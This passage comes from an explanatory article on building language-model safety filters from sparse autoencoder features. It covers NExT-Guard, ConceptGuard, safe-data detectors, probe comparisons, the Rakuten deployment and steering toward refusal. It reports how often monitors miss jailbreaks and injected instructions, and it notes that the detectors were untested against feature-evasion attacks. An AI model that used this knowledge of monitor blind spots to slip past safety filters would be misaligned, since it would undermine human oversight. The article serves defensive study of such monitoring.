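| Poisons | 2.0 (1.0) | 0.2 (0.5) | 1.2 |
| Concealment | 0.9 (0.6) | 0.1 (0.2) | 1.0 |
| Chemistry | 3.0 (4.0) | 1.0 (1.0) | 0.4 |

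Chemistry has the largest difference in means, but it comes last because its strength varies so much among the unsafe examples.

NExT-Guard typically keeps the top 32 features. Fang and colleagues also ranked features by correlation, mutual information and how well each one worked as a classifier, and they report that the rankings were highly consistent. In Mallagundla and Patel's results, too, the exact formula matters little as long as it uses the labels. When they kept the most active features without using labels, the score of one Gemma 3 4B detector fell from 96.4 to 87.4. Their two label-based rules always gave scores within 0.4 points of each other on the held-out conversations.

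The number of examples also matters, because a dictionary has so many features that some will seem to distinguish safe from unsafe examples by chance. Suppose that none of 16,384 features is related to harm and that their pooled strengths are roughly normally distributed. With 100 safe and 100 unsafe examples, the best feature would reach an s of about 0.28 by chance. With 10,000 of each, it would reach only about 0.03.

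The formula also undervalues features for rare harms. Suppose a nerve-agent feature reaches a strength of 3 on 2% of the unsafe examples and is otherwise always zero. It never gives a false alarm, yet its s is only 0.14. A list of 32 features chosen this way will lean towards the most common harms in the calibration set. If a filter has to catch rare and very serious requests, it seems safer to rank features separately for each type of harm and keep some from every list.

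### Scoring one token

While a response is streaming, NExT-Guard multiplies each selected feature's strength on the current token by that feature's s and adds up the results:

c_t = Σ s_j · v_j(t)

Here v_j(t) is the strength of feature j on token t. If c_t exceeds the threshold, generation stops at once.

Suppose the threshold for the invented features is 3.0. On one token of a response about putting something in a relative's tea, poisons has a strength of 1.5, concealment 0.8 and chemistry 2.0. The score is 1.2 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 3.4, so the detector ends the response there. On the previous token, the strengths were 1.5, 0 and 1.0 and the score was 2.2, so the response continued. The formula does not limit how much one feature can contribute, so a chemistry lesson could also trigger the rule. If chemistry reached 8.0 on some token and the other two features stayed at zero,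 the score would be 3.2.

The ranking also uses max-pooling, which can take one feature's peak from the first sentence and another's from the last, whereas the score c_t adds only strengths that occur on the same token. If two features each separate safe from unsafe conversations very well but are never active on the same token, neither may be strong enough alone to reach the threshold.

Fang and colleagues tried combining features with a more elaborate classifier, a random forest, which is made of many decision trees. They had no token labels to train it on, so they labeled a token unsafe if its conversation was unsafe and at least one of the three best features was active on it. The forest could use 10,000 features, but it did slightly worse on average than the weighted sum of 32.

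### Setting the threshold

*NExT-Guard* leaves the filter's threshold adjustable and recommends no value. The filter flags a response if any one of its tokens crosses the threshold, so small error rates per token add up. A common mistake would be to choose the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, which ignores this accumulation. If each token had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag about 4.9% of harmless 500-token responses. Keeping that figure to 0.1% would require a false-alarm rate of about two in a million per token.

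It is better to set the threshold by recording the highest score in each of many harmless responses and taking a quantile of those scores. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the value that 99.9% of harmless responses stay below. Even with 10,000 harmless responses, only ten score above it, so the estimate is rough. Measuring recall requires a separate set of unsafe examples. Prompts and responses probably need their own thresholds, since they differ in length and style.

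A filter can also act only when the signal persists. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents a streaming monitor that uses a debounced rule, which ignores brief spikes. Requiring three high scores in a row would remove many isolated false alarms, but the user would see a little more harmful text before the response stopped.

### How well NExT-Guard performed

The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here multiplied by 100. On a test set that is half unsafe, flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7. Fang and colleagues averaged F1 over three prompt datasets and three response datasets:

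| Detector | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-Guard | 90.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, the guardrail it reads | 84.4 | 77.7 |
| Best streaming baseline | 84.4 | 77.0 |
| Best baseline that reads finished text | 88.6 | 78.0 |

NExT-Guard's lead on responses comes from a single dataset, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and its parent guardrail scored 63.2. It scored slightly lower than the guardrail on the other two datasets, with 81.2 versus 84.8 on BeaverTails and 82.9 versus 85.1 on Aegis2.0.

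The SafeRLHF baselines may be too low. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a rival detector from Alibaba, reports a score of 90.9 for the same 8-billion-parameter guardrail. The Alibaba team counted the guardrail's intermediate "controversial" label as unsafe, which might explain part of the difference. But the score for another baseline, WildGuard, rises just as sharply, from 62.9 to 92.5. The two teams may have used different samples or labels. If the higher figures are right, NExT-Guard has no clear advantage on responses.

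*PGuard* also tested NExT-Guard on Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model. Its F1 scores on the three response datasets were 77–80, fairly close to the 80–85 that Fang and colleagues had reported with the same model. Scores on other datasets were much lower: 54.6 on S-Eval, 40.4 on WildGuardMix and 17.9 on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

False alarms explain at least part of this. NExT-Guard flagged 44% of responses on two sets of harmless but dangerous-sounding material. On more ordinary harmless text it flagged 4.3% on average, ranging from 0.4% for simple instructions to 8.1% for real chatbot conversations. The rival team had to calibrate the threshold itself because no official settings were available, and a stricter threshold would have reduced these figures but also recall. Even so, the results show that an average F1 on a few safety datasets is a poor guide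 to how a detector handles harmless traffic.

### When it interrupts

To test whether NExT-Guard stops responses at the right moment, Fang and colleagues took 300 responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate. Annotators marked the explicitly harmful tokens, and the first counted as the onset of harm. The researchers then recorded how far into each response each detector first triggered. NExT-Guard's triggers were distributed much like the human-marked onsets. Two detectors trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, more often triggered near the start.

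Fang and colleagues interpret the early triggers as overreactions to keywords, and their case studies include some examples. But they compare distributions, so a detector could trigger too early on half the responses and too late on the rest and still match the overall shape. The comparison also does not measure how many harmful tokens a user would have seen.

Stopping a response early can be the right decision. If the prompt asks for bomb-making instructions and the answer begins by agreeing, it makes sense for a filter to stop the answer before the first ingredient appears. *PGuard* reports as a strength that, of the unsafe responses its detector caught, 86.3% were flagged within the first tenth of the text. Early stopping is a fault only if it also cuts off harmless responses, and a test on 300 unsafe responses can't measure that.

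Fang and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models and acknowledge that they had not adapted the method to many other guardrails. They report no speed measurements and no tests against attacks designed to keep the chosen features inactive. In the *PGuard* rerun on Qwen3-8B, NExT-Guard scored 75.3 on prompts in 17 languages but 46.8 on responses, so it may need separate calibration for each language.

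### Logical rules over features

A weighted sum is hard to state as a policy. ConceptGuard uses logical rules instead: it treats each feature as on or off and blocks a prompt when enough of them are on. Its designers trained an SAE on the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, and kept 134 features with meaningful links to jailbreaks. They set each feature's threshold from its mean and standard deviation, usually 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The choice of rule made an enormous difference:

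| Block the prompt if | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature is on | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least a set number of features are on | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Enough votes accumulate across tokens | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| The total count of activations is high enough | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| All 134 features are on | 0% | 0% |

The "any feature" rule fails because false positives accumulate across the 134 features. If the features were independent and each came on for just 1.8% of safe prompts, at least one would be on for 91% of them. The rule would then be useless, even though each feature could look precise on its own.

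Even the best compromise blocks more than a fifth of safe prompts, which is far too many for a general chatbot. The use of an early layer may partly explain this, since NExT-Guard lost about 20 F1 points when it used layer 9 instead of layer 18. The features were also less distinct than they appear in the rules, as 131 of the 134 responded strongly to the same broad category, illegal and dangerous activities. A rule such as "poisons and concealment" is easy to read and audit, but it can't be more precise than the features it names.

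### Learning from safe data only

Both of these designs need unsafe examples, and new kinds of harm may not resemble them. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns what safe text looks like and flags departures from it. The method is based on the idea that similar safe texts share a small set of active features, out of the thousands in the full dictionary.

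The simpler of the two methods groups about 206,000 safe examples into clusters with similar feature strengths, then selects the features active most often across all the safe data. For a new response, it finds the nearest cluster and adds up the absolute differences between the response's strengths and the cluster's averages, using only the selected features. If three selected features average 2, 0 and 1 in the cluster and the response has 0, 3 and 1, the score is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. The threshold can be a quantile of the scores on safe data, so setting it requires no unsafe examples.

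This reverses NExT-Guard's selection. A poison feature that is almost never active on safe text is not among the most common features, so it does not count towards the score. The detector can flag unsafe text only when ordinary features are unusually strong or weak.

Chen and colleagues tested six chat models on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. The simple method reached 0.86–0.94 on the five larger models. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 26–68% of unsafe examples, while a probe trained on labelled unsafe data caught more than 90%. A standard statistical model of the raw activations, with no SAE, had an average AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.904 for the SAE method. The results therefore support learning from safe data more clearly than using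 an SAE to do it.

Unfamiliar but harmless text is a harder problem. When Chen and colleagues added two datasets of such text, AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, below chance on three of the six models. The detector was responding to novelty, which a new customer's ordinary questions can also have. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, raised AUROC to at least 0.96. This adjustment needs little labelled data, but it makes the detector depend on unsafe examples.

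Unlike NExT-Guard's main version, the method uses activations from the model that writes the answer. In these experiments, it used only the activation on the last token of a finished response. It could therefore block a bad answer before delivery, but the results do not show that it could stop one while the model is still writing it.

### A handful of linear probes

NExT-Guard's score looks less unusual once the encoder is written out. With ReLU, the strength of a feature is

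v_j = max(0, w_j · x + b_j)

where the part after the comma is a linear activation probe whose weights w_j are the feature's encoder row. With a single feature and a positive threshold τ, the rule s · v > τ is the same as w · x + b > τ/s. That is exactly a linear probe with a different cutoff.

With 32 features, the detector is a weighted sum of 32 such probes, each cut off at zero. While the same features stay active, their rows combine into one direction, Σ s_j w_j, and the detector behaves as a single linear probe. That linear function changes only when a feature switches on or off. ConceptGuard's rules work similarly, since each on-off feature is a probe with a threshold and the rules count their votes. JumpReLU changes only the point at which each probe cuts off.

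The equivalence does not hold for TopK, because whether a feature is active depends on the activations of the other features. This matters for NExT-Guard, since one appendix of the paper describes a TopK SAE and another describes a ReLU encoder.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, developers can discard the rest of the dictionary after choosing the features. For activation vectors with 4,096 entries, 32 encoder rows contain about 131,000 weights, while the full encoder of a 16,384-feature SAE contains about 67 million. Mallagundla and Patel's Gemma 3 1B detector likewise needs 1.73 million encoder weights at run time, compared with 378 million parameters for the ten full SAEs. Such a detector therefore needs little compute, for the same reason that a probe does.

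The equivalence also limits how much the SAE can improve accuracy. Feature strengths are calculated from the activation, so they contain only information that is already available to a probe. An SAE detector can be more accurate only if training the SAE to reconstruct activations finds more useful directions than training a probe on the available labels would. That is plausible when labels are scarce, because the detector only has to select and weight 32 existing directions, whereas a probe has to learn 4,096 numbers. With plenty of labels, being limited to the SAE's directions could reduce accuracy. In Mallagundla and Patel's topic experiments, detectors on raw activations were about as accurate as those on SAE features but had to be several times larger.

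A detector built from features is still distinctive because people can inspect and edit its parts. In the invented example, a reviewer can see that poisons contributed 1.8 of the 3.4 points, and concealment and chemistry 0.8 each. A single trained probe would give only the total. This explanation is only as reliable as the feature labels. A team that gets too many complaints from chemistry teachers can also delete the chemistry feature without retraining anything, but it then has to reset the threshold, because the token that scored 3.4 would score 2.6 and no longer be flagged.

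## Whether SAE detectors beat simpler ones

A team that can build a detector from SAE features can nearly always build one without them, with less work. The extra work is justified only if the SAE detector catches more, or if people need to inspect and edit its features. Simpler detectors have done better than SAE detectors in most published comparisons. The main exception, a personal-data detector at the Japanese technology company Rakuten, is also the best-documented SAE detector in commercial use.

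### What else a builder could use

The simplest alternative is an activation probe, which needs no dictionary. A fine-tuned classifier is a separate small text model, often from the DeBERTa family, that developers train on labelled examples. A judge is a general language model that developers prompt to decide whether a text breaks a rule. It needs no training, but every check requires a model call. Guardrail models such as LlamaGuard are trained like classifiers but are nearly as large as judges. According to *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), their billions of parameters make them slow, and developers have to retrain them as attacks change.

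A probe on the model already answering the user needs no extra model call and can still be accurate. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a probe on a small Llama model scored an F1 of 84.5 on a dataset of toxic chatbot messages, compared with 82.2 for a separate classifier built for that dataset.

In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, compared all these options on about 105,000 prompts from 17 public datasets. Fomin trained the probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Fomin ran the other detectors as released. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught.

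| | PromptGuard 2 (small classifier) | LlamaGuard (guardrail model) | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails and documents | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Instructions hidden in tool results | – | – | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
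| False positives on harmless prompts | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

No detector performs best in every row of the table. The judge's figures depend heavily on its prompt. Across four wordings, the same model caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. One off-the-shelf DeBERTa classifier caught none of the harmful requests, and another flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

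*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports similarly small differences between probes and guardrail models. The probes scored 0.018 AUROC higher than the best guardrail model at recognising harmful input and 0.010 lower at recognising unsafe model behaviour. An SAE detector therefore has to beat a raw-activation probe that is already competitive with guardrail models.

### A test on 113 tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which SAE features would help, expecting them to be most useful when labels were scarce or unreliable. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or a sentence is grammatical, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B.

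Their SAE probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation, using only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They tried five methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

They then asked how much a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to the available methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them. Suppose an SAE probe beats the best raw method by 0.93 to 0.92 on validation data but scores 0.90 on test data, where the raw method scores 0.91. Adding SAE probes then lowers the recorded score by 0.01. This procedure guards against the common error of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best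 on the test data.

With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain at any setting. When they flipped up to half of the training labels, plain logistic regression on raw activations did better on average than an SAE probe. They repeated these experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and got the same overall result.

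To test distribution shift, they changed the test data in eight tasks, for example by translating it or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Raw probes again did better overall. In one task, a single feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99), but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French text because it was inactive on the French phrase. Removing features that a language model had judged irrelevant recovered only a little of the lost accuracy, so most of the loss came from the relevant features.

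An Anthropic team had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed raw ones. That team max-pooled the features over all tokens, and did the same to each number in the raw activations. Max-pooling suits features, since each of them is meant to stand for something. A single number in an activation usually stands for nothing in particular, so its maximum is not very informative. Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer baseline, an attention-pooled probe:

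score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where the weights a_t are the softmax of x_t · q over all tokens

Here x_t is the activation on token t. The learned vector q determines which tokens count, and the learned vector v determines what the probe measures on them. Max-pooled SAE probes beat raw probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines also included the attention-pooled probe. A companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, says that promising SAE results disappeared throughout the project whenever the team put more work into the baseline.

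### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Their task, deciding whether a user's prompt has harmful intent, is much closer to what a safety filter does. A prompt counted as harmful even if it contained a jailbreak that worked.

The probes' training set had about 4,000 examples and combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks. Other prompts contained harmful text but only asked for something innocuous, such as a count of its words. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that were absent from the training set.

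A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 SAE features fitted it well and also did well on familiar test prompts, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite, expecting a few clean concepts to carry over to new prompts better than a dense probe, which can exploit any accidental pattern.

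The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half of the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE. The reconstruction error evidently contained information about harmful intent that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts.

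Smith and colleagues could not tell whether their SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the concept is too loosely defined to be built from a few features. A later experiment suggests that vagueness is at most part of the explanation. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations in which every true feature is known, so the targets are not vague. The best SAE still reached an F1 of only about 0.88, compared with a mean of 0.974 for linear probes trained to detect the same features. The probes had up to two million labelled activations to learn from, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where labels are scarce.

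The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They called their own results disheartening but not enough to justify that decision alone, and they also based it on negative results from other groups. They kept SAEs as one tool among several and expected them to be useful in some situations.

In their test, the raw probe scored 0.999, so SAEs could hardly have done better. The test is strong evidence that a builder with a few thousand good labels doesn't need an SAE to detect harmful intent, but it is weaker evidence about tasks on which raw probes struggle.

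### A favourable result and its baseline

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (EMNLP 2025). They tested SAE features on jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. For each text, they summed each feature's activation over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on all the features. The classifiers scored above 0.8 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, and often outperformed the baselines.

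Gallifant and colleagues compared their SAE classifier with word counts and a probe on the last token's raw activation. The SAE classifier could use evidence from every token, while the probe could use only what the model had carried forward to the last one. They left out fine-tuned classifiers because they were comparing methods that people can interpret, a reason that doesn't apply to a builder who wants the most accurate filter.

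In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution against attributing the whole disagreement between Gallifant's team and Kantamneni's to pooling. Both teams tested pooled features, but they used different models, data, feature selection and classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off conversion in their pooled experiments and found that it made performance worse, but they used 128 features rather than the whole dictionary. Nobody has rerun Gallifant's exact method against an attention-pooled raw probe.

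A high score for an SAE classifier is weak evidence unless the classifier is compared with strong alternatives. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained SAEs on probing tasks. If random features do as well, the score doesn't show that the SAE learned anything useful for the task.

### The Rakuten deployment

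Rakuten wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before passing them on for further processing. The messages were in English and Japanese, the check had to run on all of them, and missing personal data was worse than raising a false alarm. Rakuten couldn't train on customers' real data for privacy reasons, so the detector had to learn from synthetic messages and then work on real ones.

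Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the system. A sidecar model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message in chunks of up to 128 tokens. An SAE with 32,768 features, trained on English and Japanese text, encodes the residual stream at layer 12. A random forest then labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

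The researchers compared this SAE probe with an activation probe, attention-based probes and a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, all trained on synthetic data. On real messages, which varied more in length and format, the SAE probe had better recall than the other probes. Performance dropped much more for the plain activation probe than for the SAE probe between synthetic and real messages, with the attention-based probes in between. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe, and Goodfire calls this the first known use of SAEs in an enterprise guardrail.

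Goodfire also reports that the SAE probe had an F1 of 96%, while the same Llama model had 51% when prompted to act as a judge. The probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, two judges of comparable accuracy. (Goodfire's shorter customer story puts the lower figure at 15.)

Neither the cost saving nor the rise from 51% to 96% is evidence that SAEs beat simpler probes. The saving comes from reading a small model's activations instead of paying for a large model to write an answer, and Goodfire says it applies equally to activation probes. The rise from 51% to 96% compares a detector trained on labelled examples with a model given only a prompt. Goodfire notes that fine-tuning the small model can also work.

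The SAE probe compares less well with DeBERTa. Although DeBERTa is considerably smaller than the sidecar, it matched the probe's recall when a detector had to find an item's exact boundaries, and beat it when finding half of the item's tokens was enough. The second measure is arguably more relevant for a filter whose main purpose is to miss nothing. Goodfire favours the probe because a team can add detectors to the same sidecar at almost no running cost and without disturbing the existing ones. That is a good argument for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but it also applies to activation probes.

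On English-only data, the SAE probe did not outperform the activation probe. The task was also narrow, since recognizing a phone number doesn't require judging the sender's intent, while recognizing a dangerous question about poison may. The company that sells the technology produced the report with Rakuten staff, and outsiders cannot repeat the key test because the messages are private. The notes to a February 2026 podcast with Goodfire staff, Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, are more cautious. They report that SAE features are sometimes worse than raw activations for detection, and give personal data as one example.

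### Why the results disagree

Goodfire offers several explanations for why its result differs from earlier ones. The first is that the shift from synthetic to real messages was larger than the shifts other researchers had studied. Fomin's experiment allows a partial test, because every model faced the same held-out datasets. Fomin trained SAE probes as well as raw ones for three models:

| Model | Measure | Raw activations | SAE features |
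|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.912 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Accuracy | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Accuracy | 83.0% | 81.2% |

The same shift favoured raw activations in the Llama models and SAE features in Gemma, so its size cannot be the whole explanation. Both leads are also less solid than they look. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets. It trailed by seven points overall, but about five of those came from one large dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, where it scored 26.1% and the raw probe 63.1%. On Gemma, the raw probe apparently had an AUROC of 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama, which suggests that it ranked prompts well and that the fixed cutoff of 0.5 was badly placed. Resetting the cutoff might remove much of the SAE's lead.

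The kind of shift may matter more than its size. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines new combinations of known concepts. A detector might be trained on chemistry in fiction and weapons in fiction, then tested on chemistry together with weapons. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on such combinations. Real messages at Rakuten differed from the synthetic ones mainly in format, length and the mix of data types. The concept of a name was the same in both, so features for names may well still work.

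Goodfire also suggests that its small dictionary may have helped. It had 8 features for each number in the activation, while most earlier work used 32. A larger dictionary may have more feature splitting and generalize worse to new data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size made almost no difference between 16,000 and a million features. Their smallest dictionary had fewer than five features per number, a lower ratio than Goodfire's 8. They did not vary size in their tests of distribution shift, so a small dictionary could still help there. But Goodfire's Japanese-only SAE had a ratio of 32 and still outperformed the activation probe, so beating the probe evidently did not require a small dictionary.

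Another proposed explanation is that SAEs have an advantage when detectors label single tokens, rather than whole prompts as in earlier studies. Position matters when detecting personal data. *Speculative Probing* (2026) tested whether detectors could tell if a long document contained inserted personal data. A probe that read one pooled vector was right 72% of the time, while two probes that took account of position, neither of which used an SAE, were right every time on 100 test documents. At Rakuten, the activation probe also labelled single tokens, so token-level labelling alone cannot explain why it lost.

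Language is a more likely explanation for the gap. SAE probes outperformed activation probes on Japanese and on mixed data but not on English, and Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Japanese. Perhaps the model represents Japanese less cleanly than English, and the SAE, which was trained on Japanese text, compensated. The "living room" feature's failure in French doesn't contradict this, because that probe was trained only on English examples. Gallifant and colleagues likewise got their best results when they trained and tested in the same language. However, Goodfire measured the language effect on synthetic data, and its Japanese comparison used a different version of Llama, so the effect may not explain the gap on real messages.

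The two teams disagree on label noise. Goodfire mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal data in its training set and found that SAE probes generally held up better than simpler ones, even in English. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped a similar range of labels and found the reverse.

The choice of classifier might explain this, although Goodfire does not list it as a reason. Goodfire's noise tests used mostly random forests, on both raw activations and features. A decision tree splits on one number at a time, which works well if each number is a feature with its own meaning. In raw activations, a concept is usually spread across many numbers, so a tree needs many splits to approximate a direction that a linear probe captures at once. Kantamneni and colleagues' noise test used logistic regression, which is linear and avoids this problem. The activation probe in the main Rakuten comparison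 was also tree-based (boosted trees). Goodfire tried logistic regression there but kept the trees because they performed better, and the SAE probe also beat the attention-based probes. The classifier is therefore unlikely to account for the whole result, though it could account for a good part of the most striking gap.

Other evidence from 2026 does little to change the comparison. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a study of privacy filters for AI agents, reports that the best SAE probe reached 99.58% accuracy. Linear probes reached 90–100%, depending on the layer, without the considerable resources needed to train an SAE. No independent team has reproduced the Rakuten pattern on public data in a comparison that includes a well-tuned linear probe, an attention-pooled probe and a fine-tuned classifier.

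A team building a new filter can sensibly start by training a raw probe, with pooling that suits the task, and a small fine-tuned classifier. An SAE probe is worth adding to the trial if the training data are synthetic or the model handles the traffic's language poorly. The team can leave it out if it does not outperform the other two on real traffic.

### Using features to find faults in the data

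SAEs did help in several of these studies before any detector ran. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so any probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. They removed this and other accidental differences before training, so the SAE helped them build the near-perfect linear probe that outperformed it.

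Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature for full stops separated the two classes fairly well because the AI-written passages more often ended with a full stop. They could also find this without an SAE, by running a raw probe over a large body of text and looking at where it scored highest, but SAE features often already have labels on public websites.

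Fomin quantified this kind of inspection by comparing each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn. If leaving out one dataset cut the weight by more than half, he counted the feature as a shortcut, useful mainly for recognising that dataset. By this test, 28% of the top 50 features on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B were shortcuts. Deleting them raised accuracy on Gemma by only 0.7 points and lowered AUROC on Llama by 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information.

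## Steering the model's output

Steering changes a model's response, whereas a detector can only be used to decide what happens to it. In principle, a safety filter could use steering to turn a dangerous answer into a refusal. In most published tests, though, steering that made a model safer also made it worse at something else, and a short written instruction to be careful was often competitive with steering.

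### Adding, clamping and removing a feature

Let x be the activation on one token, d the feature's direction and z the feature's strength on that token. There are three basic edits:

- Adding the direction: x′ = x + αd
- Clamping the feature to a value c: x′ = x + (c − z)d
- Removing the feature: x′ = x − zd, which is a clamp with c = 0

Adding applies the same push to every token, regardless of how active the feature already is. Clamping sets the feature to the same strength at every token, so the push is largest where the feature was weakest. The Golden Gate demonstration used clamping. Engineers can calculate the added vector αd in advance, so adding doesn't require the SAE at run time, whereas clamping requires the feature's encoder row to compute its current activation z.

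The clamping formula is a short form of a procedure that Jørgensen and Hansen set out in full. The SAE encodes the activation x and reconstructs it as x̂, and the program stores the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. The program then replaces the chosen feature's strength z with c, decodes the result and adds e back. Because the decoder is linear apart from its bias, the bias and the other features' contributions cancel out, leaving x + (c − z)d.

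Without the last step, the model would receive x − e + (c − z)d, which omits everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. This would happen on every steered token, even if c equalled z and the edit should change nothing. The damage can be large. The residual-stream SAE in *Safe-SAIL* added 1.095 to the prediction loss even without steering. Some methods still leave the error out. In the algorithm from *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model continues directly from the decoder's output, so some of the measured quality loss may come from the SAE rather than the steering.

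The invented activation from the first worked example, x = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), shows the difference. Its chemistry feature has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 1.9, its instructions feature has direction (0, 0, 1) and strength 0.9, and the reconstruction error is (0.06, 0.08, 0.10). Clamping chemistry to 5 adds 3.1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.86, 2.48, 0) to x, which gives (3.06, 4.08, 1.00). The longer procedure decodes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0, 1) = (3.00, 4.00, 0.90), then adds the error to get the same result. If the engineer forgot to add the error, the third number would be 0.90 instead of 1.00, which would unintentionally weaken the instructions content by a tenth.

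Subtracting the chemistry feature's estimated contribution gives (0.06, 0.08, 1.00), which still contains 0.1 of the chemistry direction because the encoder underestimated the feature and left the shortfall in the reconstruction error. Subtracting the whole component along that direction, d, using x′ = x − (d · x)d, leaves exactly (0, 0, 1.00), but it also removes anything other features contributed along d.

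Editing one feature also changes the readings of others. The directions for chemistry and poisons have a dot product of −0.48, so clamping chemistry to 5 lowers the poisons feature's input by about 1.5. If the poisons feature had been active at strength 1, its reading would drop to zero. A filter that both monitors and steers at the same layer should therefore take its readings before editing.

### Finding features that change the output

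A feature's label describes the text it responds to, which is a poor guide to what happens when engineers change the feature. The most direct way to find out is to test candidate features. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidates' activations to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and counted refusals. Five features increased refusals, feature 22373 most strongly and consistently.

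In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) automated the search for features to steer with. They had the model answer many prompts, marked each answer as a success or a failure, and computed the correlation between success and each feature's strength on the tokens the model wrote. One version of the method keeps the best feature in each layer and adds it at its average strength in successful answers. A second version also tests steering with each of these features and discards any that don't help. Of the 31 features selected by correlation for each task on Llama-3.1-8B, 27 passed this test for refusing harmful requests, but only 5 passed for a hard general-knowledge exam.

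CC-Delta, from Apple, looks for features that a jailbreak changes. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, run each harmful request through the model twice, once alone and once inside a jailbreak prompt that contains the request word for word. They compare feature strengths only on the words that the two prompts share. Because those words are identical, any difference must come from the surrounding text. The method then does the following:

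1. It averages each feature's strength over the shared words and subtracts the jailbreak average from the plain average.
2. It drops features whose difference is nonzero in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably respond to the prompt's template.
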